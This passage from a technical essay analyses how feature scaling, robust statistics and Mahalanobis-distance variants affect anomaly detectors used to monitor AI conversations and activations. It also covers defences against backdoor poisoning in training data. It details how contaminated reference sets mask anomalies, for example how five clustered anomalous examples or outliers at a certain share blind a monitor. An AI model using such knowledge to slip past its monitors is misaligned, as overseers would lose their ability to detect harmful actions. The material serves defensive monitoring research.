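- If it keeps the two groups apart and the outlier joins the group at +3, the sum of squares is about 100 + 0.98(M − 3)².
- If it merges the two groups and gives the outlier its own cluster, the sum is about 1,000, because the average squared distance of the 100 values from their joint mean is 10.

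Suppose k-means fits two centres to 100 normal values, half near −3 and half near 3, plus one outlier at M. Once M exceeds about 33, the squared error is lowest with one centre on the outlier and the other at 0, in the empty gap between the normal groups. A detector that scores items by their distance to the nearest centre then gives new items at either place a score of 0, while a typical normal item scores about 3. With 10,000 normal values, the outlier would have to lie beyond about 303 to have this effect.

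A single point can also tilt a principal component. Suppose 99 normal items have two uncorrelated features centred at 0, with variances of 4 and 1, so the first component lies along the first feature. Adding one item at (20, 20) turns the component about 35 degrees towards that item. If the detector scores items by reconstruction error from this component, the outlier's score falls from 20 to 5.0, which is masking. An ordinary item at (4, 0), which the original component reproduced perfectly, now scores 2.3. That is more than twice the standard deviation of the normal items' errors before the outlier was added, so the outlier also causes swamping.

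Nearest-neighbour scores use no means or variances, and one stray reference item has little effect on them when k is greater than 1. They fail when the reference set contains k or more anomalies close together, because a new anomaly of the same kind then has its k-th neighbour inside the group and gets a low score. With k = 5, five such examples are enough, even in a reference set of 100,000. The local outlier factor has the same weakness, because the density is high around both the new item and its neighbours. Raising k to 50 would expose groups of up to 49 anomalies, but it would also raise the scores of harmless conversations of any kind with fewer than 50 examples in the reference set.

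### What robust scaling repairs

Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range or the MAD. The table shows how the score of outliers 20 standard deviations out depends on their share of the reference set. The MAD is multiplied by 1.4826, as before.

| Share of outliers | Mean and standard deviation | Limit for any distance | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
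| 5% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 18.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14.2 |

When outliers make up 10% of the data, none can score above 3 after standardisation, however distant it is. With robust scaling, a 1% share of outliers hardly changes the scores, because the feature's weight falls by only about 2%. Premise 3 is that the remedies in use do not remove the dependence described in premise 1. Robust scaling comes close to refuting this premise for the estimated scales when features are smooth and outliers are a small share of the data.

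A rule with a breakdown point of 50% can fail well before half the data are bad. Hsiao simulated samples of 500 values in which a growing share came from a second bell-shaped distribution. When its centre was 10 standard deviations away, the boxplot rule broke down at 25% outliers and the MAD rule at 37%. At 5 standard deviations, they broke down at 19% and 20%. The MAD grows gradually as outliers accumulate. At 20% outliers, the limit of three MAD units above the median is about 4.5 standard deviations from the main distribution's centre, so roughly 30% of outliers centred at 5 fall below it.

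Real measurements gave a similar result. Among 2,001 radiation readings from a balloon, an established procedure had identified 396 outliers, or 20%. The MAD rule flagged 347 and the boxplot rule 297. Hsiao's method looks for unusually large gaps between sorted values. In the simulation with the closer outliers, it kept working until they made up 47% of the sample, but it tended to flag too many values.

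Robust scaling fails when too many values are identical. If 80% of the reference conversations contain no tool calls, the median, the MAD and the interquartile range are all 0, and the formula divides by zero. The MAD is zero whenever more than half the values are equal. For a count with many zeros, the interquartile range is zero when about three quarters of the values are zero, because the zeros then cover both quartiles. The builder can drop the feature, leave it unscaled or divide by a small constant. If that constant is 0.001, a conversation with a single tool call is 1,000 units from the median. Features that are usually zero may be among the most useful for a monitor because they can reveal rare actions.

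Robust scaling also doesn't fix a threshold set from contaminated scores. Suppose the builder sets the threshold so that the highest 1% of the reference set exceeds it. On a clean, bell-shaped feature, this threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If outliers centred at 20 make up 2% of the reference set, the threshold lies near 20, and a new item at 10 passes. Rescaling cannot help because it leaves the order of the values unchanged.

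### Ranks, clipping and trimming

A rank transform replaces each value with the share of reference values below it. If normal values range from 0 to 10, a reference value of 1,000 hardly changes their ranks. But new values of 11 and 900 get the same rank, so the transform doesn't show how extreme an anomaly is.

Clipping moves every value beyond a limit back to that limit, which has a similar effect. Suppose the limit is 3 standard deviations, one item is 20 standard deviations from the mean in a single feature, and another is 2.2 from the mean in each of two features. Clipping reduces the first item's distance to the centre from 20 to 3 and leaves the second's at 3.1, so the milder item now ranks as more anomalous. A builder can avoid this by clipping reference values only to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and scoring new items unclipped.

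Trimmed k-means protects the centres from outliers by adding one step to each round of ordinary k-means. After assigning each item to a centre, the algorithm sets aside the items farthest from their centres, a fixed share α of the total, and computes the new centres from the rest.

In the example with 100 normal values and one outlier, setting aside one item makes the correct grouping far better again, with a sum of squares of about 100 against nearly 1,000. The algorithm can still miss this grouping if it starts with a centre on the outlier, because the outlier's distance to its centre is then zero and the algorithm never sets it aside. Running it from many starts and keeping the best result usually solves this.

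Choosing α is harder. If the algorithm sets aside one item but five anomalies sit together at 50, the remaining four can still take over a cluster. If α is too large, the algorithm may discard a small group of normal items, such as the few Swahili conversations in a mostly English set. That group then has no centre of its own, so the detector gives high scores to similar harmless conversations.

Robust versions of PCA limit how much distant items affect the components. A simple version moves each item straight towards or away from a robust centre until it is at distance 1, then computes the components, so that only each item's direction from the centre affects them. In the earlier example, the outlier at (20, 20) then turns the component by less than 1 degree instead of 35. If 20% of the items lie in the outlier's direction, however, the component still turns by about 18 degrees. Another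 version computes the components from a robust covariance estimate, which relies on the most tightly packed part of the data.

A different version splits the table of reference data into a part that a few components can explain and a part in which most entries are zero. This works well for isolated errors, such as a wrongly recorded length, but less well when many anomalies are unusual in the same combination of features, because the method can treat their shared pattern as a component. All these versions may also leave out a direction in which only a few normal items vary, which gives those items high reconstruction errors.

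### Does min-max scaling keep extremes visible?

Researchers disagree about whether a scaler's sensitivity to outliers is a weakness. In *Multi-Perspective Content Delivery Networks Security Framework Using Optimized Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Moubayed and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks in the access logs of a network that delivers web content. They chose min-max scaling partly because it is more sensitive to outliers than standardisation, and they expected this sensitivity to help their algorithms detect anomalies. Ruff and colleagues chose robust scaling to limit the effect of outliers, because their data might be contaminated.

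A test needs at least two features. Suppose 1,000 reference items have values spread evenly from 0 to 10 on both features, except for one outlier at (1000, 5). The table shows how far four items, including the outlier, are from a typical item at (5, 5).

| Item | Min-max scaling | Standardisation | Median and interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1000, 5), the reference outlier | 1.0 | 31.5 | 199 |
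| (30, 5), new | 0.025 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| (5, 30), new | 2.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| (5, 10), normal | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The reference outlier is still visible after min-max scaling because it is twice as far away as a normal item at the edge. But it is less visible than under the other two scalers and ranks below the much milder anomaly at (5, 30). The equally mild anomaly at (30, 5) is practically undetectable, with a score one-twentieth of the normal item's.

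More features make this worse because min-max scaling limits a reference outlier to a difference of one unit per feature. With 99 clean features of this kind beside the first one, the outlier's value in the first feature would add about 1 to its squared distance from the centre. Normal variation in the other features adds 8.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so about 9% of normal items would score above an outlier that is typical in every other feature.

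The claim rests on a confusion between the scale's sensitivity to outliers and the score's. An outlier greatly changes the minimum or maximum, and the larger range then makes anomalies in that feature look smaller. With a clean reference set, min-max scaling does keep new extremes visible, but so do the other scalers. Yang and colleagues write that normalisation methods often perform very similarly. Their results are not evidence for the claim, because one of their two detectors, an isolation forest, ignores linear scaling, and the other, a Gaussian mixture model, largely adapts to it. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and it can adapt in this way if each cluster can have any covariance matrix.

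### Robust scaling in real data

In their thyroid example, Ruff and colleagues scaled the data using the median and interquartile range, which raised the best validation AUROC from 0.839 to 0.986. The data came from 3,772 patients, of whom 93, or about 2.5%, had the disease. Ruff and colleagues used 60% of the patients for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, and kept the sick patients in the training set but did not label them. Their detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the training data. It measures the similarity of two patients x and y as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

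The researchers tried 11 values of γ and kept the best. Changing γ multiplies all squared distances by the same factor, so it can't correct an imbalance between features. After scaling, the final detector reached an AUROC of 0.992 on the test set and missed no case of disease, with a false positive rate of 14.8%. The researchers had set the detector to accept a rate of about 15% because a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary further test.

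The comparison was with unscaled data, so the improvement doesn't show that robust scaling is better than standardisation. Standardisation might have done nearly as well, since at 2.5% contamination a standardised outlier can still score up to 6.2. The figure for unscaled data may also be too low, because the best γ was the largest on the list and a larger one might have improved the result.

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, also used robust scaling when they compared 33 detectors on 52 data sets. They subtracted each feature's median and divided by its interquartile range, because anomalies affect these less than they affect the mean and standard deviation. Each detector scored all the data at once, without labels, so its reference set included the anomalies. In nine of the data sets, anomalies made up more than 25% of the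 items (up to 75%), which is beyond the breakdown point of the interquartile range.

The extended isolation forest, which splits the data along slanted lines instead of one feature at a time, had the highest mean AUROC (0.770), followed by distance to the k-th nearest neighbour (0.745) and LOF (0.617). The order changed on 17 data sets with mostly local anomalies, which lie in regions that are sparse only compared with nearby normal regions. On these, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours did best (0.737), followed by LOF (0.695) and the extended isolation forest (0.646).

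An earlier study by Campos and colleagues ranked LOF among the best methods. Bouman and colleagues think this is mainly because the study used a few data sets with low shares of anomalies, where masking and swamping affect LOF less. Their own results suggest that the type of anomaly also matters. Isolation forests may be less vulnerable to masking because each tree uses a small sample. If 1% of the data are anomalies, a sample of 256 items contains only about two or three of them.

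Duplicates can also mask anomalies, because an anomaly with more than k copies has its k-th neighbour at distance zero. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2023) used values of k from 5 to 29. Its preprint excluded duplicate items, which many detectors cannot handle, and this left 72 anomalies in a web traffic data set called "http". The published version has 2,211, or about 31 copies of each on average. From the preprint to the published version, the mean AUROC of the k-th neighbour method fell from 0.769 to 0.745, while that of the extended isolation forest barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.770. Masking by duplicates would produce this pattern, but the two versions also differ in some of their data sets, so the cause is uncertain.

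Because every detector received the same robustly scaled data, the study doesn't show how much the scaling contributed. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that researchers should analyse anomaly detection pipelines both as a whole and component by component. For scaling, that would mean running the same detectors on the same contaminated data with several scalers. But no scaler would separate an anomaly from its own copies, because identical items stay at distance zero however the features are weighted.

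## The Mahalanobis distance and its hidden dependence on scale

Standardisation and robust scaling treat one feature at a time. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how features vary together. It uses the mean μ of the reference set and its covariance matrix Σ, a square table with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal holds the features' variances. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of features i and j, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. The squared distance of an item x is

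d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by the feature's variance and adds the results, so it gives the Euclidean distance after standardisation.

Correlations between features can make the Mahalanobis distance very different from the Euclidean distance, even after standardisation. Suppose a monitor records the number of tool calls and the number of tool results in each conversation. Nearly every call produces a result, so the two features have a correlation of 0.99. Conversation A is two standard deviations above the mean in both features. Conversation B is two above in calls and two below in results. After standardisation, both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.0 and 28.3. A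 is just a busy conversation, while B has many calls without results, perhaps because something deleted the results from the log.

### Whitening and invariance

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a transformation called whitening, which has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the item.
2. Express the item in terms of the principal components of the reference set, so that its i-th coordinate is lᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ), where uᵢ is the i-th component.
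3. Divide each coordinate by √λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance of the reference set along that component.

After whitening, the reference set has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The squared Euclidean distance from the centre is

l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

This equals d²(x), because the inverse of Σ has the same components as Σ, with variances of 1/λᵢ.

The distance does not change under any invertible linear transformation of the features. Suppose a builder replaces every item x by Ax + b, where the matrix A has an inverse. The mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. The new squared distance is

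(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Feature scaling is the case where A is diagonal. The proof also covers rotations and mixtures, such as replacing calls and results with their sum and difference. It holds for the covariance matrix of any reference set, provided that matrix is invertible and the builder recomputes it after the transformation. It does not cover nonlinear changes such as logarithms.

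For a detector of this kind, premise 1 is false about scale. Standardising the features first does not change the distances, so the builder cannot give a feature more weight by rescaling it. If attackers on one service make unusual numbers of tool calls, for example, multiplying that feature by 10 has no effect, because the covariance matrix cancels the factor.

### Small spreads, large weights

The weight of each direction is 1/λᵢ, so directions in which normal data barely vary count the most. A deviation of 0.1 scores 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, while a deviation of 5 scores 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10.

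This is useful when the small spread reflects a rule that normal items follow. Conversation B scores 28.3 because it breaks the rule that calls produce results, although neither of its counts is unusual on its own.

Dividing by a small spread does harm when that spread has nothing to do with what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose one feature is the delay before the server stores a message, with a mean of 0.50 seconds and a spread of 0.01. If a software update adds 0.1 seconds, every harmless conversation scores about 10. Standardisation has this weakness for single features. Whitening extends it to every combination of features, and among thousands of features, many combinations may hardly vary, for reasons nobody has examined.

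The smallest variances are also the hardest to estimate. If 500 uncorrelated features all have variance 1, the variances estimated from 1,000 reference examples range from about 0.09 to 2.9 along the principal components. The detector then weights some directions more than 30 times as heavily as others by chance alone.

This also affects thresholds. With bell-shaped data, the reference examples in this case have an average squared distance of about 500, but new normal items average about 1,000, because the detector's weights are fitted to chance patterns in the reference set. A threshold set from the reference scores would therefore flag nearly every new conversation. A builder can set a realistic threshold using normal items that were left out of the covariance estimate.

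### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

A reference set of n examples varies in at most n − 1 directions. With 200 prompts and activations of 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,897 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero. Several workarounds exist, and most make the distance depend on feature scale again.

The **pseudo-inverse** weights each direction by 1/λᵢ where the variance λᵢ is positive and by zero elsewhere. An item that differs from the reference set only in a direction where the reference examples never varied scores 0, even though its deviation is unprecedented. Rescaling the features doesn't change the distance for items that lie within the directions spanned by the reference set. It can change the distance for other items, because the pseudo-inverse discards the part of their deviation outside these directions, and the features'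 units determine which part that is.

The pseudo-inverse also can't find outliers within the reference set. Whitening turns any three points that are not on a line into an equilateral triangle, whose corners are all equally far from its centre. Likewise, 200 linearly independent prompts all end up at a distance of 199/√200, or about 14.1, the largest standardised value possible in a sample of that size.

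Another repair is to **add a constant** ε to every variance on the diagonal of the matrix. The weight of a direction becomes 1/(λᵢ + ε), which is finite even when λᵢ is zero. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 100 and 0.01, and the builder adds 1 to both variances. An anomaly ten standard deviations out in the second feature deviates by 0.1 and scores 0.1/√1.0001, or about 0.1. That is a tenth of the score of an ordinary item one standard deviation out in the first feature, which is 100/√10,001, or about 1.0. If the second feature were measured in a unit a thousand times smaller, its standard deviation would be 10 and the same anomaly would score 9.95.

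Builders often present the constant as a technical detail. For example, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to predict when a robot is about to fail at a task, and adds a constant much smaller than 1 to the diagonal "for numerical stability". The effect of such a constant depends on the variances, because a constant much smaller than 1 can still be much larger than the smallest variance.

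**Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage**, from 2004, replaces Σ by (1 − α)Σ + αmI, where m is the average variance of the features and I is the identity matrix. A formula estimates from the data the α that should bring the result closest to the true covariance matrix. The distance stays the same if all features are multiplied by the same factor, because m scales along with Σ, but it changes if only one feature's unit changes. In the example with spreads of 100 and 0.01, the average variance is 5,000. With 1,000 bell-shaped examples, the formula gives an α of only about 0.004, but this adds 20 to the smaller variance, which was 0.0001. The method is designed to keep the average error across the matrix small, and an error of 20 is negligible next to the larger variance of 10,000.

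The **diagonal version** sets all covariances to zero and keeps only the variances, which amounts to standardising the features. Changes of unit have no effect, but the detector no longer detects broken relationships between features, so conversation B scores 2.8 instead of 28.3. *COMBOOD* (2026) offers a setting that ranges from the full covariance matrix to independent features.

**Truncation** keeps only the components with the largest variances and whitens those. The choice of components depends on the features' units, as in any use of PCA.

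The table compares these methods on the example with spreads of 100 and 0.01. The last column lists the changes to the features that leave every score the same.

| Method | Ten standard deviations in the second feature | One standard deviation in the first | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 10 | 1.0 | any invertible linear transformation |
| Pseudo-inverse | 10 | 1.0 | rotation, one factor for all features |
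| Constant of 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | rotation |
| Ledoit-Wolf, 1,000 examples | 0.02 | 1.0 | rotation, one factor for all features |
| Diagonal version | 10 | 1.0 | a separate factor for each feature |
| First component only | 0 | 1.0 | rotation, one factor for all features |

A builder can standardise the features before adding the constant or shrinking the matrix. Units then have no effect, and the constant is easier to interpret because every feature has variance 1. With a constant of 1, the two items in the table score 7.1 and 0.7. But the repair still reduces the weight of feature combinations that have little variance. Conversation B scores 28.3 with no constant, 20 with a constant of 0.01 and 2.8 with a constant of 1. Premise 3 thus holds for only some repairs, and whether it holds can depend on whether the code standardises the features before or after the repair.

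### Uninformative directions and the relative distance

Even with a perfectly estimated covariance matrix, a strong signal in one direction can disappear among many directions without any. Researchers have studied this mainly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into classes. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed measuring the distance from a picture's features to the mean μ_k of each class k, with one covariance matrix for the spread within all classes:

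d_k²(x) = (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

The smallest of these distances is the anomaly score.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, simulated two classes of items with 1,024 features. (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) The classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first feature and did not differ in the others. Each class had a standard deviation of 0.25 in every feature. The anomalies were at −3 and +3 in the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so that feature alone was enough to identify them. Yet the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 83.13%.

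The first feature adds 8², or 64, to an anomaly's squared distance. A normal item's squared distance is the sum of 1,024 random terms, and this sum has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. A gap of 64 between two distributions this wide gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

RMD_k(x) = d_k²(x) − d₀²(x)

Here d₀² uses the mean and covariance matrix of the whole reference set, ignoring the classes. The score is the smallest RMD_k. The 1,023 features that don't differ between classes contribute almost the same amount to both terms and cancel. In the first feature, the classes are far apart, so the overall spread is about 1.03 instead of 0.25. An anomaly's deviation in that feature therefore adds 64 to the first term but only about 8 to the second. The AUROC rose to 100%. Both terms are Mahalanobis distances,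 so feature scale doesn't affect the relative distance either, provided the inverses are exact.

The gain was smaller on real pictures. A classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had to recognise pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 74.98% and the relative distance 81.08%. Only the 120 components with the largest variances separated the two collections. Using only the top components did nearly as well, with 79.72%, but the cut-off was the one that scored best on the test data, and a builder without examples of anomalies could not have found it.

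The largest improvement was on text. On CLINC, a collection of user requests that includes some outside the categories an assistant supports, switching from the plain distance to the relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.48% to 91.98% with features from the language model BERT. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the supported categories, the plain distance reached 97.92% and the relative distance 97.62%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative features.

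The relative distance has two drawbacks for a monitor. It cancels real anomalies along with noise in features that all classes share. In the simulation, a deviation of ten standard deviations in the second feature would add 100 to both terms and leave the score almost unchanged. It also needs more than one class. If the reference set is a single group of normal conversations, the two terms are identical and every item scores 0.

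Discarding low-variance directions isn't always safe either. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the test on several image models, using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance components. Some models needed just a few high-variance components, and others needed most of them. One did best with mainly the low-variance components.

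### Vector length

Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 with the same direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them, depends only on these directions. For two vectors x and y of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

The nearest neighbours among unit-length vectors are the items with the highest cosine similarity. Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of a feature vector can largely determine its Mahalanobis distance, so *Mahalanobis++* scales each vector to unit length before estimating the means and the covariance matrix.

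An image model called SwinV2 classified pictures better than an older model did, but the Mahalanobis distance was much worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures with SwinV2's features. The distance assumes that the features in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance matrix. In 1,024 dimensions, vectors from such a distribution would all have nearly the same length. SwinV2's feature vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. Pictures with longer vectors got higher scores, whether they were familiar or not.

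To confirm this, Müller and Hein multiplied the vectors of the unfamiliar pictures by a constant and left those of the familiar pictures unchanged. The detector caught every unfamiliar picture when they doubled the vectors, but none when they halved them or even replaced them with zeros.

A vector of zeros can pass as normal because it can be closer to a class mean than real items are. In a Gaussian class with 1,024 features, a typical item has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from the class mean, and practically no item is much closer. If the origin is at a squared distance of 300, it is in an empty region, but it gets a lower anomaly score than almost any real picture. Flagging unusually small distances as well as large ones would catch such cases.

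Müller and Hein tested unit-length vectors with 44 image models and five collections of unfamiliar pictures. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar pictures, and reported the share of unfamiliar ones it missed. The table instead shows the share it caught (recall), averaged over the models. NINCO is the only collection from which researchers have removed familiar objects.

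| Score | Recall, all five collections | Recall, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 57.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length (Mahalanobis++) | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 50.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 61.1% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.1% | 38.5% |

Normalisation improved the plain Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2, recall on NINCO rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. The nearest-neighbour method also used unit-length vectors, so its lower recall suggests that the covariance matrix adds useful information once differences in length are removed. One model, whose recall rose from 4.5% to 55.5%, accounts for about 1.2 points of the 7.6-point average gain.

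The false alarms were also spread across more classes after normalisation. With SwinV2, the flagged familiar pictures came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. If every class had the same 5% false-alarm rate, about 920 classes would have had at least one, so some classes still had disproportionately many.

Two of the three models that did not benefit from normalisation were trained with a procedure that already produces vectors of similar length. Normalisation lowered recall by almost three points for each of these two. Janiak and colleagues found a smaller benefit on 12 models, with average recall rising from 62.8% to 64.0%. Two of the 12 did worse with unit-length vectors, and recall for one of them fell from 64.3% to 61.3%.

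Janiak and colleagues therefore propose dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. With β = 0 the vectors keep their length, with β = 1 they all have length 1, and values in between reduce the differences in length. The best β varied widely between models and between collections of unfamiliar pictures. They chose β for each model from familiar pictures alone, using two measures of how the features spread, and average recall rose to 64.7%. Setting β = 1 for every model is simpler and gave an average only 0.7 points lower.

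Unit-length normalisation has spread to other fields. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses it on features from tissue images.

### One oversized coordinate

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, which depends on the units of the features. This division is not a linear transformation, so the invariance proof doesn't apply. If a builder multiplies one feature by 1,000 before normalising, that feature almost entirely determines the length.

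Normalising vectors to unit length makes them comparable in total size but doesn't change the imbalance between their coordinates. For example, suppose vectors have 100 coordinates, where the first is always 1,000 and the other 99 have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After normalisation, the first coordinate is nearly 1 and the others have a standard deviation of about 0.001. If two items have opposite values in all 99 ordinary coordinates, their cosine similarity is still 0.9998. Without the first coordinate, it would be −1. Language models have such oversized coordinates.

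An exact inverse covariance matrix would correct the imbalance after normalisation, because it divides each small coordinate by its small spread. Adding a constant to the covariance matrix's diagonal before inverting it can undo this correction. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) recommends unit length partly for cases where one component dominates the variance, and then adds 0.00001 to every variance. In the example, an ordinary coordinate has a variance of only 0.000001 after normalisation, a tenth of the constant. Suppose one of the 99 coordinates had an original standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. An anomaly ten standard deviations out in that coordinate would score 0.32, while an ordinary deviation of one standard deviation in another coordinate would score 0.30.

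The problem is worse if the oversized coordinate varies. Suppose it is 500 in half of all normal items and 1,000 in the other half, and is unrelated to the other coordinates. Dividing each item by its length then doubles the ordinary coordinates of the first group relative to the second. On one ordinary coordinate, an item five standard deviations out scores 3.2 if its oversized coordinate is 1,000, while an item only three standard deviations out scores 3.8 if its oversized coordinate is 500. The plain Mahalanobis distance ranks them correctly because it keeps the oversized coordinate's variation separate from that of the others.

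Müller and Hein's advice is therefore sound when all the coordinates grow and shrink together, but can backfire when a single coordinate determines the length. Standardising each coordinate before dividing by length removes the imbalance, provided outliers have not distorted the estimated spreads.

### Robust covariance and poisoned data

Outliers distort a covariance matrix as they distort a single standard deviation, and the effect is greatest in the directions with the smallest variances. In the example of tool calls and results, suppose 2% of the reference conversations are centred five standard deviations above the mean in calls and five below in results. The standard deviation along the direction in which calls and results differ rises from 0.1 to about 1. Conversation B's distance falls from 28.3 to 2.7, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would miss it.

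The minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, estimates the mean and covariance matrix from the most tightly packed part of the reference set. It looks for the h examples, usually between half and three quarters of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the examples occupy. Trying every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm approximates the best one:

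1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of a small random subset.
2. Find the h examples with the smallest Mahalanobis distances according to these estimates.
3. Recompute the estimates from those h examples and return to step 2 until the selection stops changing.

The determinant never rises from one round to the next. The algorithm runs from many random starts, keeps the result with the smallest determinant, and scales the matrix up slightly to make up for the outer examples it left out.

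This method is also invariant to linear transformations. A transformation A multiplies every subset's determinant by the same factor, the square of A's determinant, so the same subset still has the smallest one. When h is half the examples, the breakdown point is about 50%. The method therefore largely removes the dependence on both scale and outliers, which would refute premise 3. But h must be larger than the number of features, or every determinant is zero. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, protecting against contamination of nearly half the examples would take more than 8,000 examples, and accurate estimates would take many more. With fewer, the builder has to truncate or add a constant, and the dependence on scale returns.

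Robust covariance estimation has been tested in detecting backdoor attacks. In these attacks, someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data, and each example contains a trigger, such as a small mark on a picture. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looked for poisoned examples along the direction in which the model's internal features vary most. This works when the means of the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart relative to the variance within each group. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) added robust estimates of the mean and covariance matrix and used them to whiten the features before looking for the most variable directions.

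A small example shows why both robustness and whitening matter. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of all examples are poisoned and have a value of 8 in the second direction. The poisoned examples raise the variance in the second direction to about 4.

- Without whitening, the first direction varies most, and the search looks in the wrong place.
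- Ordinary whitening divides by spreads that include the poison, so both variances become 1 and neither direction stands out.
- Robust whitening divides by the clean spreads of 10 and 1. The variances become 1 and about 4, and the second direction exposes the poison.

Hayase and colleagues report that their method, SPECTRE, completely removed the backdoor whenever one of the standard attacks they tested had succeeded. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) later supplied some of the theory. It constructs cases in which filtering without whitening, or after ordinary whitening, fails to reduce the share of poisoned examples, and proves that robust whitening works under the same assumptions. However, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a new attack on condensed training sets and found that it separated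 the poisoned examples in pictures of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10.

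## Language model activations as a space for distances

Premise 2 is that monitors compute distances on features of unequal scale, from reference sets with outliers. For a monitor that reads activations, the features are the coordinates of a vector with thousands of entries. Distances between such vectors depend on the number of coordinates and on how much the coordinates differ in scale.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

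Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 1, so its length is close to √4,096, or 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The distance between two such activations is about √8,192, or 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. Among 10,000 reference examples, the nearest to a typical query would be about 87 away and the farthest about 94. With only two coordinates and a query at the centre, the nearest would be about 0.01 away and the farthest about 4.3.

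Distance concentration is the tendency of the distance to the nearest item to approach the distance to the farthest as the number of dimensions grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999) that it occurs under much broader conditions than independence of the coordinates. In their experiments, it could occur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

One response is to change the distance. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2 of a more general formula:

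d_p(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^p + |x₂ − y₂|^p + … + |x_D − y_D|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula adds up the absolute differences. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metric in High-Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) reported that values of p below 1 gave more meaningful distances and better k-means clusters.

Concentration alone doesn't prevent detection, because a detector only needs anomalies to score higher than normal items. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, an anomaly whose coordinates all have a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1 has a length of about 67.2. This is 4.5 standard deviations above the normal length, so a detector that scores items by length would reach an AUROC of 0.999. If the anomaly instead differs by 5 in a single coordinate, its length rises only to about 64.2 and the AUROC is 0.58. Having many dimensions helps when an anomaly affects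 most of them slightly, but hurts when it affects a few strongly, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues.

Real groups in the data can also remain detectable when distances concentrate. Suppose the reference set contains two groups whose centres differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. Two items from the same group are still about 90.5 apart, and two from different groups are about 96 apart. This 6% difference is more than five standard deviations, so an item's nearest neighbours practically always come from its own group. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) makes the argument in general terms, treating data as a ground truth plus noise and calling distances meaningful if they are informative about the ground truth. Concentrated distances may or may not be meaningful in this sense, and nearest neighbours can reflect the ground truth even when noise makes up most of the distance.

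### Hubs and the effect of standardising

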